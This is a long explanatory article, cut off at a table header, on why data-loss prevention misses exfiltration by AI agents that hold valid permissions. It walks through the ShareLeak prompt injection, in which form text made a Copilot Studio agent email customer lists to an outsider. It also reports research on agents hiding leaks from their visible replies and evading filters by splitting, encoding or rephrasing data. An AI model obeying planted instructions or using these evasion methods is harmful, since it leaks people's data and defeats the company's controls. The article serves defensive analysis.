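# Why data-loss prevention fails when an AI agent is authorised to send the data

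## Data-loss prevention, authorisation and AI agents

Data-loss prevention (DLP) is the set of rules and software an organisation uses to try to detect or stop sensitive data leaving it. Such data includes credit card numbers, health records, unpublished accounts and customer lists. DLP developed around employees, such as a departing salesman who copies a folder to a USB stick or a manager who forwards a spreadsheet to a private address. An AI agent, a language model that chooses and runs actions through software tools to complete a task, can send the same data by the same routes. It may do so because an outsider planted text where the agent would read it. DLP can fail in that situation even though the agent never exceeds its permissions.

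### What DLP does and where it sits

*Data Loss Prevention (DLP)*, a Washington University in St. Louis page that takes its definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes programs that "detect and prevent the unauthorized use and transmission of sensitive data". Microsoft, which sells DLP as part of Purview, says the aim is to keep users from sharing sensitive data with people who shouldn't have it.

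IT Brew's *Is data leak prevention built for AI?* describes the early 2000s, when staff worked in one office and data could leave by only a few routes, chiefly email and USB drives. Data-loss prevention products now monitor network traffic, endpoints (laptops, phones and servers) and cloud services. Microsoft's can cover mailboxes, SharePoint document sites, Teams chats, Windows and Mac computers, file servers on a company's premises, other firms' cloud applications and web traffic to chatbots. Administrators choose which of these locations a policy applies to.

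Within a location, a DLP rule pairs a condition with an action. One of Microsoft's sample conditions is an email that carries 95 social security numbers to a recipient outside the organisation. Some rules inspect the data in this way, while others only control which services an app or agent may use together. The software can record the event, warn the user, block the transfer unless the user gives a written reason to override, or block it outright. Administrators can also run a policy in simulation mode, which reports matches without applying any actions. Below, a flag is anything that records or reports a suspicion, and a block is anything that prevents the attempted action from running.

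### Authorisation as a separate question

Authorisation is the decision that an identity may perform a given action on a given resource. It follows identification, where a person or program states who or what it is, and authentication, where it proves this. The NIST guide by Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) describes a widely used method that bases the decision on attributes of the subject, the object and the requested operation, and sometimes on conditions in the environment. A policy sets which combinations are allowed.

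An accountant can be authorised to open the payroll file and to send email without being authorised to email the file to a friend. DLP exists largely to prevent such transfers, so it has always dealt with people who hold valid permissions.

In the accountant's case, data-loss prevention could rely on a person who knew roughly what the company would want. Microsoft tells its customers that a successful deployment depends as much on trained users as on well-tuned policies, and it recommends using on-screen tips to teach staff before turning on stricter settings. An agent can have instructions about company policy too, but it also reads text from strangers, which can compete with those instructions.

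Standards bodies are still working out how authorisation should apply to agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from NIST, proposes building on existing standards such as OAuth, in which a program presents a token to prove what access it has been granted. The paper leaves open how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has gathered from several places, and whether the user may see the combined result. It drew more than 600 formal responses. Galluzzo, a co-author, was scheduled to present the feedback and next steps at a conference in November 2026 (*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, 2026).

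### Agents, tool calls and indirect prompt injection

The US government's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (NIST, 2026) defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus software that equips the model with tools for "a range of discretionary actions". The actions are discretionary because the model picks them at run time, which separates an agent from an ordinary script.

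The process is a loop. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write each step as

a<sub>t</sub> ~ f( · | p, Tr<sub>t−1</sub>, M<sub>t</sub>)

Here f is the language model and a<sub>t</sub> is the action it produces at step t. The model works from the user's request p, the record Tr<sub>t−1</sub> of earlier actions and their results, and a stored memory M<sub>t</sub>. The action is often a tool call, which is a single request to run a tool with its inputs, such as an email's recipient and body. The tool runs, its result is added to the record, and the model chooses again. Anything a tool returns, including a stranger's message, therefore becomes part of the model's input when it chooses its next action.

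Companies rarely build all this from scratch. Agent-building platforms such as Microsoft Copilot Studio and Salesforce Agentforce supply the loop and connectors, which are ready-made links to services such as a mailbox or a customer database. The Model Context Protocol, a shared standard, similarly lets agents discover and use outside tools and data. Andrew Bales, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew that the older pattern, in which a user downloaded information and then shared it with someone outside, no longer holds. An agent can reach the data source directly.

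In indirect prompt injection, someone with no access to the agent hides instructions in material that the agent will read, and the agent follows them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs. A candidate hides an instruction to approve the CV in its text, and the model may comply. He attributes this weakness to the way a language model predicts the next token (a fragment of text) from all of its input, without enforcing the separation between commands and data that a database engine can. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the older security term for a program that someone without authority tricks into misusing the program's authority.

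However, an agent cannot ignore every instruction from outside. A recipe that tells a cooking assistant to bake at a certain temperature is outside text, and the user wants the assistant to follow it. Siu and colleagues therefore count an instruction as an indirect injection only if it came from an unauthenticated source and the resulting action does not serve the task that the user set. The second condition is hard to automate because it requires judging the action's purpose. They describe perfect judgement of this kind as an ideal that real defences can only approximate.

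*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a public competition run by the security firm Gray Swan with several AI developers and government institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models of late 2025, across 41 scenarios. To succeed, an attack generally had to cause a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, with at least some successes against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because participants could see the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, the researchers treat the results as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks. The competition did not measure how often attacks happen in the world.

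Newer models do better. According to The Decoder, Anthropic reported that attackers on a Gray Swan test succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, and in none of 129 browser scenarios. These figures can't be compared directly with the competition's, because a rate after 15 attempts is a harsher measure than a rate per attempt. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, notes that the competition has continued through August 2026 and that its goals include private-data exfiltration, the transfer of data to someone who should not receive it.

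A low success rate still matters when an attacker can easily try many times, as with a public web form. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 200 attempts would give about a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and a company may notice 200 strange messages.

### One agent, three emails

A company might put an enquiry form on its website and assign an AI sales agent to answer it. When someone submits the form, the agent reads the text, checks the customer list and replies through the company's email account. It has permission to read the whole list, since any customer might write in, and to send mail to any address, since most enquirers are outside the company.

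The agent might send any of these emails:

| Email | Contents | Recipient | Origin of the request | Should it go out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer reply | One customer's own record | That customer, at the address on file | The customer's enquiry | Yes |
| Colleague summary | A short account of an enquiry | A member of the sales team | The company's instructions to the agent | Yes |
| 200-record email | The records of 200 customers | An outsider | Text planted in the form | No |

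The agent uses the same identity, tool and permission each time. In Hu and colleagues' terms, the subject is the agent's account, the object is the company mailbox and the operation is "send". A policy could also take the recipient and the contents into account, but a plain grant of permission to send mail does not, so it gives the same result for all three. More generally, Siu and colleagues note that an identical action can be legitimate or a violation depending on who asked for it and for what purpose.

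The 200-record email can go out while every component works as specified. The form accepts text from the public, as intended. The model reads that text and produces a well-formed tool call. The mail service confirms that the agent's token is valid and delivers the message to the address on it. Nobody has stolen a password or broken into a server. The ShareLeak demonstration in Copilot Studio follows much the same steps.

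Part of the problem is that "unauthorized", in the definition of DLP, can mean two things. Sending the customer list to an outsider is unauthorised in the everyday sense, because the company never meant to disclose it, but authorised in the access-control sense, because the account is allowed to send mail. A security team is therefore mistaken if it treats the valid permission as evidence that the disclosure was acceptable.

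### How the email gets past DLP

The company may well have data-loss prevention, but whether it helps depends on what happened at the control. Three different failures there can each let the same email reach the same outsider.

The control may never have examined the transfer. If a company's policy covers staff laptops and SharePoint but not the mailbox the agent sends from, its rules won't apply to the agent's email, however good they are. Timing also limits coverage. Microsoft's DLP scans new messages in Exchange, its email service, but not mail already stored there, and a policy generally takes about an hour to take effect after an administrator turns it on.

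Another possibility is that the control examined the email and found no match. A rule that counts social security numbers can work as written and still miss 200 records made up of names, telephone numbers and order values. Tightening the rule is hard because the agent's replies to customers also send customer details to addresses outside the company. A rule that stopped every such message would stop the agent doing its job.

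Finally, the control may have flagged the email without blocking it. The policy might have been in simulation mode, or it might have been set only to send an alert for an analyst to read later. On-screen warnings suit agents particularly badly because they rely on a person reading them before pressing "send". Cybersecurity Insiders' *AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026), which the security vendor Netskope distributes, describes agents whose actions finish before any human reviews them. An alert that arrives after the email has gone may help the company warn its customers, but it cannot recall the data.

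Survey figures tend not to separate these cases. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *DLP in the AI Era* (2026), a survey of 433 IT and security professionals, only 16% of those who had suffered data loss said that DLP blocked their most significant incident before the data left. IT Brew reports that, in the same survey, just over a third of incidents were discovered after the data had gone. The sponsor, Jazz, sells a competing kind of DLP and has an interest in a low number. The survey also covers data loss in general, most of which may not have involved agents. Even if the 16% is accurate, it does not show how many of the other incidents went through an unmonitored channel and how many got past a rule that failed to match.

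The company with the sales agent can use this distinction to decide what to repair. If the DLP system never received the message, the company has to extend coverage to the agent's mailbox, and rewriting the rules won't help. If the system inspected the message and found no match, the company has to revise the rule's condition. If the dashboard shows an alert that correctly describes the 200 records, detection was adequate, and the company has to change what the software does when a rule matches.

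## The ShareLeak demonstration in Copilot Studio

ShareLeak is a flaw in Microsoft Copilot Studio that let text in a web form cause an AI agent to email customer data to an outsider. Capsule Security, an Israeli start-up, found it in November 2025 and demonstrated it in a proof of concept. Microsoft has since patched it. The attack closely resembles the case of the sales agent and the 200-record email, but in Capsule's test one of Microsoft's own safety mechanisms reportedly flagged it and the agent still sent the data.

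Most of the public detail comes from two news articles published on 15 April 2026: Louis Columbus's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026), in VentureBeat, and CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026). Both rely on research by Capsule, which had a commercial interest in the subject. On the same day, Capsule announced $7 million in funding and launched a product that checks agents' actions before they complete, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Capsule Security launches with $7M to secure AI agents at runtime* (2026). Help Net Security's *Capsule Security debuts with $7 million funding to secure AI agent behavior* presents ShareLeak among the "proof points" for that product.

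Microsoft confirmed the flaw, fixed it and credited Capsule with the discovery, according to the copy of Microsoft's advisory data in STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026). This confirmation supports the central finding that an outsider could extract sensitive information, but it doesn't cover everything the articles report about how the safety controls behaved.

### From the form to the email

The attack started in a form connected to SharePoint, where companies keep documents and lists of records. Anyone could write in the form's comments field, and Capsule filled it with text that imitated a system message, which developers use to give a model its standing instructions.

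When the agent picked up the submission, Copilot Studio joined the comment directly to the agent's system instructions. Columbus reports that nothing between the form and the model sanitised the input. The stranger's comment therefore looked like part of the model's configuration, and the model followed the planted instructions instead of the developer's. CSO Online gives the root cause as the weakness David C described, the lack of a reliable separation between instructions and data.

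The planted text contained an instruction to query the SharePoint lists connected to the agent, which held customer data, including names, addresses and phone numbers. The person filling in the form had no access to the lists, but the agent did because its builder had connected them. The agent then used Outlook to email the data to an address controlled by the attacker, in this case Capsule.

Naor Paz, Capsule's chief executive, told VentureBeat that an agent becomes exploitable when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Willison (2025) had already called this combination the "lethal trifecta". In ShareLeak, the lists held the private data, the form brought in the untrusted content and Outlook let the agent send data out. Removing any one of the three would have stopped this attack, but an agent that answers enquiries from the public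 may well need them all.

### Which control flagged the attack

Columbus reports that Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious during Capsule's testing but did not stop the data from being sent. The DLP never triggered, according to Columbus, because the email went through a legitimate Outlook action that the system treated as authorised.

The safety mechanism flagged the attack but failed to stop it, while the DLP reportedly did not react at all. Citing ShareLeak as a case of an ignored DLP alarm would therefore be a mistake, and could lead a company to spend time rerouting DLP alerts that, on this account, never existed.

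The evidence that the safety mechanisms flagged suspicious behaviour is somewhat better than the evidence that DLP never fired. CSO Online also reports the flag but does not mention DLP, so the claim about DLP rests on VentureBeat's account of one company's test. CSO Online's wording differs slightly from VentureBeat's. It says the data left "even when" the mechanisms flagged the behaviour, which may mean that they flagged only some of the runs.

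Other summaries conflate the two controls. *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks*, by the security vendor Adversa AI, states that prompt shields and DLP policies "detected but did not block" exfiltration in independent research. If that research is ShareLeak, the statement is wrong about the DLP policies.

### Whether the patch failed

The VentureBeat headline has caused some confusion. A reader could easily take "The data exfiltrated anyway" to mean that Microsoft patched the flaw and the data kept leaking. The dates point the other way:

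| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 November 2025 | Capsule finds the flaw |
| 5 December 2025 | Microsoft confirms it |
| 30 December 2025 | Microsoft reserves the identifier CVE-2026-21520 |
| 15 January 2026 | Microsoft deploys the patch |
| 22 January 2026 | Microsoft publishes a short public record of the flaw |
| 15 April 2026 | Capsule publishes its research |

The dates for the identifier and the public record come from MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). The other dates come from Columbus, and SiliconANGLE's report also dates Capsule's disclosure to 15 April.

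In the VentureBeat article, the word "anyway" follows the sentence about the safety mechanisms, meaning that the data left despite the flag. Columbus reports no test after 15 January, and he advises companies to look for signs of compromise between 24 November and 15 January, which would be odd advice if he thought the leak had continued. Neither article gives a date for the test run. But Capsule must have had something to show Microsoft before Microsoft could confirm the flaw on 5 December, so the demonstration almost certainly came before the patch.

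The suggested audit window opens on the day Capsule found the flaw, but the flaw must have existed before then, and the public accounts don't show when it began. A company checking for past misuse would do better to start from the day it connected a public form to the agent.

Later retellings nevertheless say that the patch failed. Claw Times used the subheading "The Patch That Didn't Hold" and described the patch as four months old, when it was three. It cites VentureBeat and CSO Online and reports no new test. Weber, in an article with the same title as VentureBeat's, wrote that Capsule found the data still leaking despite the patch. SwissFinanceAI, which published Weber's article, identifies Weber as an AI editorial agent and lists only the VentureBeat article as a source. Both retellings probably come from a misreading of VentureBeat's headline.

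There is no published evidence that the patch holds against reworded attacks either. According to CSO Online, Microsoft made the fix internally and customers didn't have to do anything, which also means they can't inspect what changed. The fix may cover many variations of the attack if Microsoft now keeps form text separate from the agent's instructions, but a different wording might get through if Microsoft configured a filter to recognise Capsule's text. The security firm Zenity suspected a filter of this kind after Microsoft fixed an earlier Copilot Studio flaw in 2025, according to its account on the Cloud Security Alliance's site.

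### Whether anyone used it to steal data

An entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks*, states that attackers exploited the flaws "in practice (not just theoretical)". An AI system generated that text, and a notice on the page states that it does not represent the OECD's official views. The entry doesn't identify a victim and seems to count Capsule's demonstration as a real attack.

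The official sources contradict it. According to STAR Labs, Microsoft lists the flaw as "Not Exploited". CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, recorded exploitation as "none" on 24 January 2026, in an assessment attached to the MITRE record. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) shows that the flaw was not in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used.

Some news coverage from that week could be mistaken for reports of a real attack. TechTarget's *News brief* summarised the research under the heading "Hackers hit SharePoint via prompt injection", although the hackers were Capsule's researchers. The same brief covers CVE-2026-32201, a different SharePoint flaw that attackers were exploiting at the time. CISO Whisperer's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* more carefully describes what the flaws "could have allowed".

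"Not exploited" means that Microsoft knew of no attack, though one could still have taken place. CISA made its assessment almost three months before Capsule published the details. A successful theft would also have been easy to miss, since the only trace might be an email sent from the company's own account through a tool the agent was allowed to use. Microsoft runs the service and is best placed to look for such traces, so its "not exploited" status deserves some weight, but the advisory data does not show how thoroughly it looked.

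### CVE-2026-21520 and its score

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number publicly identifies a single vulnerability, so that vendors, customers and researchers know they mean the same one. Microsoft assigned CVE-2026-21520 to ShareLeak and scored its severity 7.5 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS).

The score combines how easy a flaw is to exploit with how much harm it can do. GCVE (2026), which reproduces the entry from the US National Vulnerability Database, gives both parts:

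3.9 (exploitability) + 3.6 (impact) = 7.5

The first figure is the highest possible for this type of flaw because an attacker could work over the internet, needed no account or special conditions, and did not have to trick an employee into clicking anything. The second figure is lower because the attack has a high impact on confidentiality but does not alter data or shut anything down.

Some coverage calls the flaw "critical" and some calls it "high". Its CVSS score of 7.5 falls in the "high" band, while Microsoft rated it "critical" on its own scale. Neither rating measures how many companies were exposed, which would depend on how many had built an agent that read a public form, could query customer lists and could send email outside the company.

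The record describes an unauthenticated attacker who can view sensitive information over a network. It classes the flaw as command injection, an older category for software that executes input as a command, and does not mention prompts, SharePoint, email or DLP. A Copilot Studio customer who read it in January would have learned that a flaw had existed, but not which agents to examine. Capsule published that information 90 days after the patch.

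### Why the CVE was unusual

Capsule called Microsoft's decision to assign a CVE to a prompt injection flaw in an agent-building platform "highly unusual", Columbus reports. A CVE normally identifies a defect in a particular product, which the vendor fixes by correcting the code. Prompt injection fits this pattern poorly because it exploits a general weakness of language models. Microsoft can block one route that injected instructions take into the platform, but the underlying model may still follow instructions that arrive by another route.

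Responsibility is also harder to assign on an agent-building platform. The customer decides which forms the agent reads, which lists it can query and whether it can send email, so the vendor can argue that a leak resulted from the customer's choices. Salesforce took roughly this position on PipeLeak, a similar flaw that Capsule found in Agentforce. According to CSO Online, Salesforce called the route by which data left "configuration-specific". Microsoft issued a CVE for ShareLeak, in effect accepting that at least part of the fault lay in its product.

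In 2025 Microsoft had already assigned CVE-2025-32711, with a score of 9.3, to EchoLeak, a prompt-injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. That product is a finished assistant, so Microsoft could not as easily attribute the flaw to something a customer had built. For Copilot Studio, stack.watch's *Microsoft Copilot Studio* lists two CVEs from 2024, one for information disclosure and one for a flaw that let attackers gain extra privileges. It lists none from 2025, although Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* described data theft through prompt injection in Copilot Studio that year. Microsoft rated Zenity's finding critical and fixed it, apparently without giving it a CVE under that product's name. The comparison supports Capsule's description.

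However, Capsule may be reading too much into the CVE, which could reflect Microsoft's disclosure policy as much as any new view of who is responsible for prompt injection. Microsoft publishes CVEs even for cloud-service flaws that it has already fixed and that leave customers with nothing to install. In an August 2026 advisory for a different Copilot flaw, Microsoft said the CVE's purpose was "to provide further transparency". ShareLeak was also a flaw in a cloud service, and Microsoft had already fixed it when the CVE record appeared.

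### What the public record leaves out

The news coverage and the official record leave several gaps that affect what other companies can learn from the case.

- They do not identify the detector that flagged the request. Microsoft uses classifiers that look for prompt injection, and one of these is a plausible candidate, but "safety mechanisms" could cover other things.
- They do not give the detector's mode. It may have been set only to record suspicions, or it may have been meant to block and failed. The flag may also have come too late, after the email had gone.
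- They do not give the number of attempts, the number of successes or the model behind the agent. A demonstration that worked once in fifty attempts and one that worked every time would both count as a proof of concept, but they would imply different levels of risk.
- They do not name the DLP product or describe its settings.

The last gap matters most for judging DLP. Columbus's explanation, that the system treated the Outlook action as authorised, makes sense for a connector rule, which decides only which services an agent may use together. If an administrator had allowed SharePoint and Outlook in the same agent, such a rule would not have blocked the email, whatever it contained.

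The explanation is weaker for a content rule, which scans the message or checks its recipient, because a valid Outlook action should not have exempted the message from such a rule. If a content rule did cover the agent's mailbox, it must have failed to match for another reason, perhaps because its conditions did not cover names, addresses and phone numbers.

The agent may also not have been covered by any DLP policy. In 2024 Embrace The Red's *Protect Your Copilots* warned that DLP for Copilot Studio was off by default. Microsoft may have changed that default by November 2025, and Capsule may have turned DLP on for its test. ShareLeak is good evidence that planted text could make an agent leak data through tools it was permitted to use, but without knowing the DLP settings, we can't tell how a policy written to stop customer records from leaving would have performed.

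## What data-loss rules inspect

Microsoft uses the name data-loss prevention (DLP) for two kinds of rules. Connector rules limit which services an agent can combine, and content rules check the data, its sensitivity label or its recipient. Administrators manage connector rules in the Power Platform admin centre and content rules in Purview, so a company can truthfully say it uses DLP when it has only one kind.

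### Connector rules

The Power Platform is Microsoft's family of tools for building apps, automated workflows and, through Copilot Studio, agents. Its administrators sort connectors into three groups, called Business, Non-Business and Blocked. According to Microsoft's *Connector classification*, connectors in the same group can share data, connectors in different groups can't, and nobody can use a connector in the Blocked group. For an agent with connectors c<sub>1</sub> to c<sub>n</sub>, the rule comes down to one condition:

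g(c<sub>1</sub>) = g(c<sub>2</sub>) = … = g(c<sub>n</sub>) ≠ Blocked

Here g(c) is the group to which the administrator assigned connector c. The condition includes neither the message nor its recipient. The group names don't reflect a judgement about the data either, since Microsoft describes "business" and "non-business" as simply labels.

Suppose the company with the sales agent keeps its customer list in SharePoint and sends mail through Outlook. If both connectors are in the Business group, the rule lets the agent read the list and send email, and checks nothing else. It allows the agent to email 200 records to an outsider, just as it allows the agent to email one record to the customer it describes. Microsoft says Copilot Studio enforces these policies in real time and disables the Publish button for an agent that breaks one. But a stranger's form submission doesn't add a connector,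 so the agent still complies with the policy however hostile the text is.

Microsoft doesn't let ordinary data policies block the connectors for SharePoint or Microsoft 365 Outlook, because common Office workflows depend on them. A newer type of policy, which forbids every connector that an administrator hasn't approved, can restrict them. With an ordinary policy, the administrator can still put the two in different groups, which stops any one agent from using both. Microsoft's *Manage data policies* shows how to make a similar separation between SharePoint and the connector for Outlook.com, the consumer mail service. Copilot Studio also lists SharePoint separately as a "knowledge source", so the administrator would have to classify that entry too.

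This separation would stop the sales agent's 200-record email, but also every legitimate reply and any other workflow in the same environment that reads SharePoint and sends work email. That may be why some published policies keep SharePoint and Outlook together. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Connectors and Data Loss Prevention policies*, part of a government blueprint, puts both in the Business group, as does *DLP Policy*, an archived NHS page. An agent built under either policy could use both.

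Finer settings exist, but they don't help much with Outlook. According to Microsoft's *Connector action control*, administrators can permit or forbid individual actions only on connectors that they can also block. Outlook can't be blocked, so they can't leave its reading actions on and turn off "send". Another setting restricts the addresses that a connector may contact, but it covers only six connectors, and Microsoft 365 Outlook is not one of them. Even for those six, it applies only when the builder has typed in a fixed address, and an agent usually fills in the recipient at run time.

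Microsoft has enforced data policies on Copilot Studio agents in all customer organisations since early 2025, before Capsule tested ShareLeak. The 2024 warning that DLP for Copilot Studio was off by default is therefore out of date. However, an organisation has no data policies until an administrator creates one, so enforcement has no effect before then.

Connector rules have an advantage over content rules because an attacker can't get past them by rewording anything. If Gmail and SharePoint are in different groups, an agent that reads the customer list from SharePoint has no Gmail tool to misuse.

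### Patterns, fingerprints and classifiers

Content rules inspect a message or a file. Microsoft describes software that searches for keywords and for text matching a pattern, called a regular expression, such as the groups of digits in a social security number. It can then run a validation function, such as the check-digit calculation for card numbers, and look for supporting evidence nearby. These methods suit data with a fixed format but are much weaker on names and postal addresses. A sentence such as "profits will fall by a third" may contain nothing for them to match.

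A fingerprint identifies a known document rather than a type of data. In Microsoft Purview, an administrator uploads a blank form, such as a patent template, and the software converts its pattern of words into a small file for comparison. The method misses password-protected files, files that contain only images and files that lack some of the original form's text, according to Microsoft's *Implement document fingerprinting*. Administrators can allow partial matches, which Microsoft recommends for catching modified versions. If they require a complete match, a changed footer or a newer file format can prevent one.

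Fingerprinting a blank form would do little to protect a customer list. Microsoft also offers Exact Data Match, which looks for values from an organisation's own records, such as its customers' telephone numbers. This fits the sales agent's case better, because it can recognise a customer's number even when that number looks like any other.

Trained classifiers learn from examples and can take the surrounding words into account. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a payments company that combines a trained model with pattern rules, since the same number can be harmless or sensitive depending on the sentence. The company's engineers say this reduces exposure but may not catch every sensitive value.

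*Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that detectors of personal data score above 90% on standard tests, using a measure that combines missed items with false alarms. But they fail when the text differs from what their developers prepared them for, as medical records differ from customer-support chats. The paper found no design that was best in all cases. A company would learn more from testing a detector on its own agent's emails than from the published score.

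### Labels and recipients

A sensitivity label is a tag, such as "Confidential", that a person or program attaches to a file or email. A rule can check the label without interpreting the text. However, Bertram (2026) warns in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* that a file can have a "Highly Confidential" label while no rule for Copilot checks that label.

Labels can also get lost when an agent copies data into a new message. Microsoft has partly fixed this. Since July 2026, files that Microsoft 365 Copilot generates have inherited the highest label among their sources, as the consultant Kusenberg's *Copilot Created the Document* (2026) found in a demonstration. But an email from a Copilot Studio agent may not inherit the label of a SharePoint list, so a company would need to test this. *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (WindowsForum,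 2026) reports a planned control, estimated for January 2027, that would keep unlabelled sensitive items out of answers from Microsoft's Cowork assistant. It would not restrict where an agent sends data.

Recipient conditions check where a message is going. Microsoft's *Data Loss Prevention policy reference* includes conditions for particular addresses, for domains (the part after the @ sign) and for content shared outside the organisation. An attacker can't disguise the address the way they can disguise the data, because the mail system needs a working address to deliver the message. But a condition for outside recipients can't distinguish the sales agent's customers from attackers.

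By default, an Exchange policy applies to everyone in the organisation, but an administrator can restrict it to email sent by members of certain groups. A policy restricted to a group called "All staff" would therefore miss email from an agent whose mailbox is outside that group.

All outbound Exchange mail, including mail from automated workflows, passes through a transport service that applies the organisation's mail rules, according to Office365ITPros' *How to Block Email Forwarding from Power Automate* (2020). Microsoft's *Email exfiltration controls for connectors* describes hidden headers that identify automated mail, so that administrators can block it and exempt particular workflows. Microsoft documents these headers for Power Automate and Power Apps, so a company should check that its Copilot Studio agents produce them before relying on them. Rules that check a message's content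 or recipient don't need the headers.

### How rewriting defeats matching

Content matching works only if some recognisable feature of the data survives in the outgoing message. This problem predates AI agents. Shapira, Shapira and Shabtai (2013), in *Content-based data leakage detection using extended fingerprinting*, noted that rephrasing or even minor changes could bypass a fingerprint. They proposed comparing short groups of words that need not be adjacent, which made the method more robust to rephrasing.

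An employee who wanted to evade a document fingerprint used to have to rewrite the text. An agent routinely rewrites what it reads when it composes a new message, so it can prevent a match even when nobody has told it to hide anything.

Summarising can remove the features that a rule looks for and keep the sensitive part. A summary might leave out every account number but still show which customers are about to leave. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) tested a related problem with 20 texts that identified people or organisations only through their circumstances, such as an executive whose spouse works at a competitor. A small language model judged that 95% of the original texts identified their subject. The figure was still 95% after software removed patterns or names, and it was 100% after another model rephrased the texts. The sample is too small for a precise rate, but removing the usual identifiers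 made no measurable difference. A DLP rule that looked for the same identifiers would have had little to match.

Encoding changes the characters while letting the recipient recover the original. Even simple disguises, such as replacing letters with digits, can be enough to evade detection. *PerceptFence* (2026) presents a tool that screens what AI assistants see during screen sharing. After an update, the tool neutralised 61% of test cases with invisible characters inserted, 66% of those with look-alike letters and only 20% of those with digits in place of letters. The paper also reports that the tool scored 92% on text in screen images, against 58% for a common open-source detector. The results on disguised text are more persuasive than this comparison, because developers have little reason to understate their own tool's performance.

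Exchange rules can catch some cruder methods. An administrator can block any email with an attachment that is password-protected or that the software couldn't scan. Encoded text in the body of an email wouldn't trigger either condition, because the software can read the characters even if it doesn't recognise what they represent.

### Checking the reply instead of the tool call

Even a good content rule is useless if it is applied to the wrong output. Some safety checks examine only the answer an agent shows its user. Such a check would miss 200 customer records in the sales agent's tool call if the agent reported only that it had answered the enquiry.

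Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, measured this gap at eBay. They built a test agent on qwen2.5:7b, a small open-weight model, and asked it to summarise a web page. The agent automatically fetched the page, which contained instructions to send secret data from the agent's context to a server that the researchers controlled. The team varied three things:

- where the instructions were: the title, the page description, the body or the link text
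- how the agent reached the page: directly or through redirects
- how it was told to send the data: whole or in four pieces

The team ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times. The agent contacted the server in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%), and in none of the 120 control runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's visible reply looked harmless, so a check on the reply would have missed nearly all of them.

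Splitting the data made the attack less reliable but harder to detect. The agent contacted the server in 238 of 240 runs when told to send the data whole, and in 185 of 240 when told to split it. The first request contained detectable sensitive data in 96.7% of the whole-data runs and 26.3% of the split runs. These detection figures need some caution because, for split runs, the paper reports a lower rate for the first three requests (15.8%) than for the first request alone, which is impossible under its definition.

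The researchers also tested defences, with 30 runs each, against instructions in the page body to send the data whole:

| Defence | Agent tried to send | Request got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the agent's standing instructions | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags marking web text as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Warning and tags together | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| List of approved domains | 100% | 0% |
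| Filter for suspicious web addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking strings | 0% | 0% |

The last two rows are the closest to DLP, and both show zero in the final column. But a filter that checks a request after the model has written it shouldn't change how often the model tries to send the data, and attempts fell from 100% to 23.3% in one row and to zero in the other. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes reformatted the data or avoided random-looking strings, but any reformatted requests that got past the filter would have appeared in the final column. Without a better explanation for the drop in attempts, the zeros are poor evidence of how well content inspection works.

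Nor did the team test these filters against split data, although the paper claims that splitting bypasses simple DLP. For the filter for random-looking strings, the claim follows from the arithmetic. The filter calculates a value's entropy, a measure of how varied its characters are:

H = −Σ p<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>i</sub>

Here p<sub>i</sub> is the share of the value made up by each distinct character. The filter blocks values that are both longer than 10 characters and above 4 in entropy. A four-character piece is too short, and its entropy can't exceed log<sub>2</sub> 4 = 2, so every piece would pass.

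The 88.1% is not an estimate for current commercial agents. Lan and colleagues describe their setup as favourable to the attacker, with the secret already in the agent's context and only minimal standing instructions. They argue that stronger models might be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better, but the much lower success rates in the Gray Swan competition are evidence against this. The gap between the reply and the tool call is likely to matter for stronger models too, because it depends on which of the two is checked.

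Checks can miss messages between agents as well. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested teams of agents built on older models such as GPT-4o. Sensitive data that the task didn't require appeared in the final output in 27.2% of runs. The rate rose to 68.9% when the agents' messages and shared memory were also counted. The paper says that checking only the output misses 41.7% of violations, but that figure appears to be the difference between the two rates. If so, it is 41.7% of all runs, or about 60% of the runs with a violation. The study counted unnecessary sharing between agents even if nothing left the organisation, and did not measure tool calls at this scale, so it is weaker evidence about exfiltration than *Silent Egress*.

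### The three emails under each rule

The table below applies each type of rule to the sales agent's emails. In this example, the content rules cover the agent's mailbox and block any matching message, and the records contain names, telephone numbers and order values.

| Rule | Customer reply | Colleague summary | 200-record email | Main blind spot |
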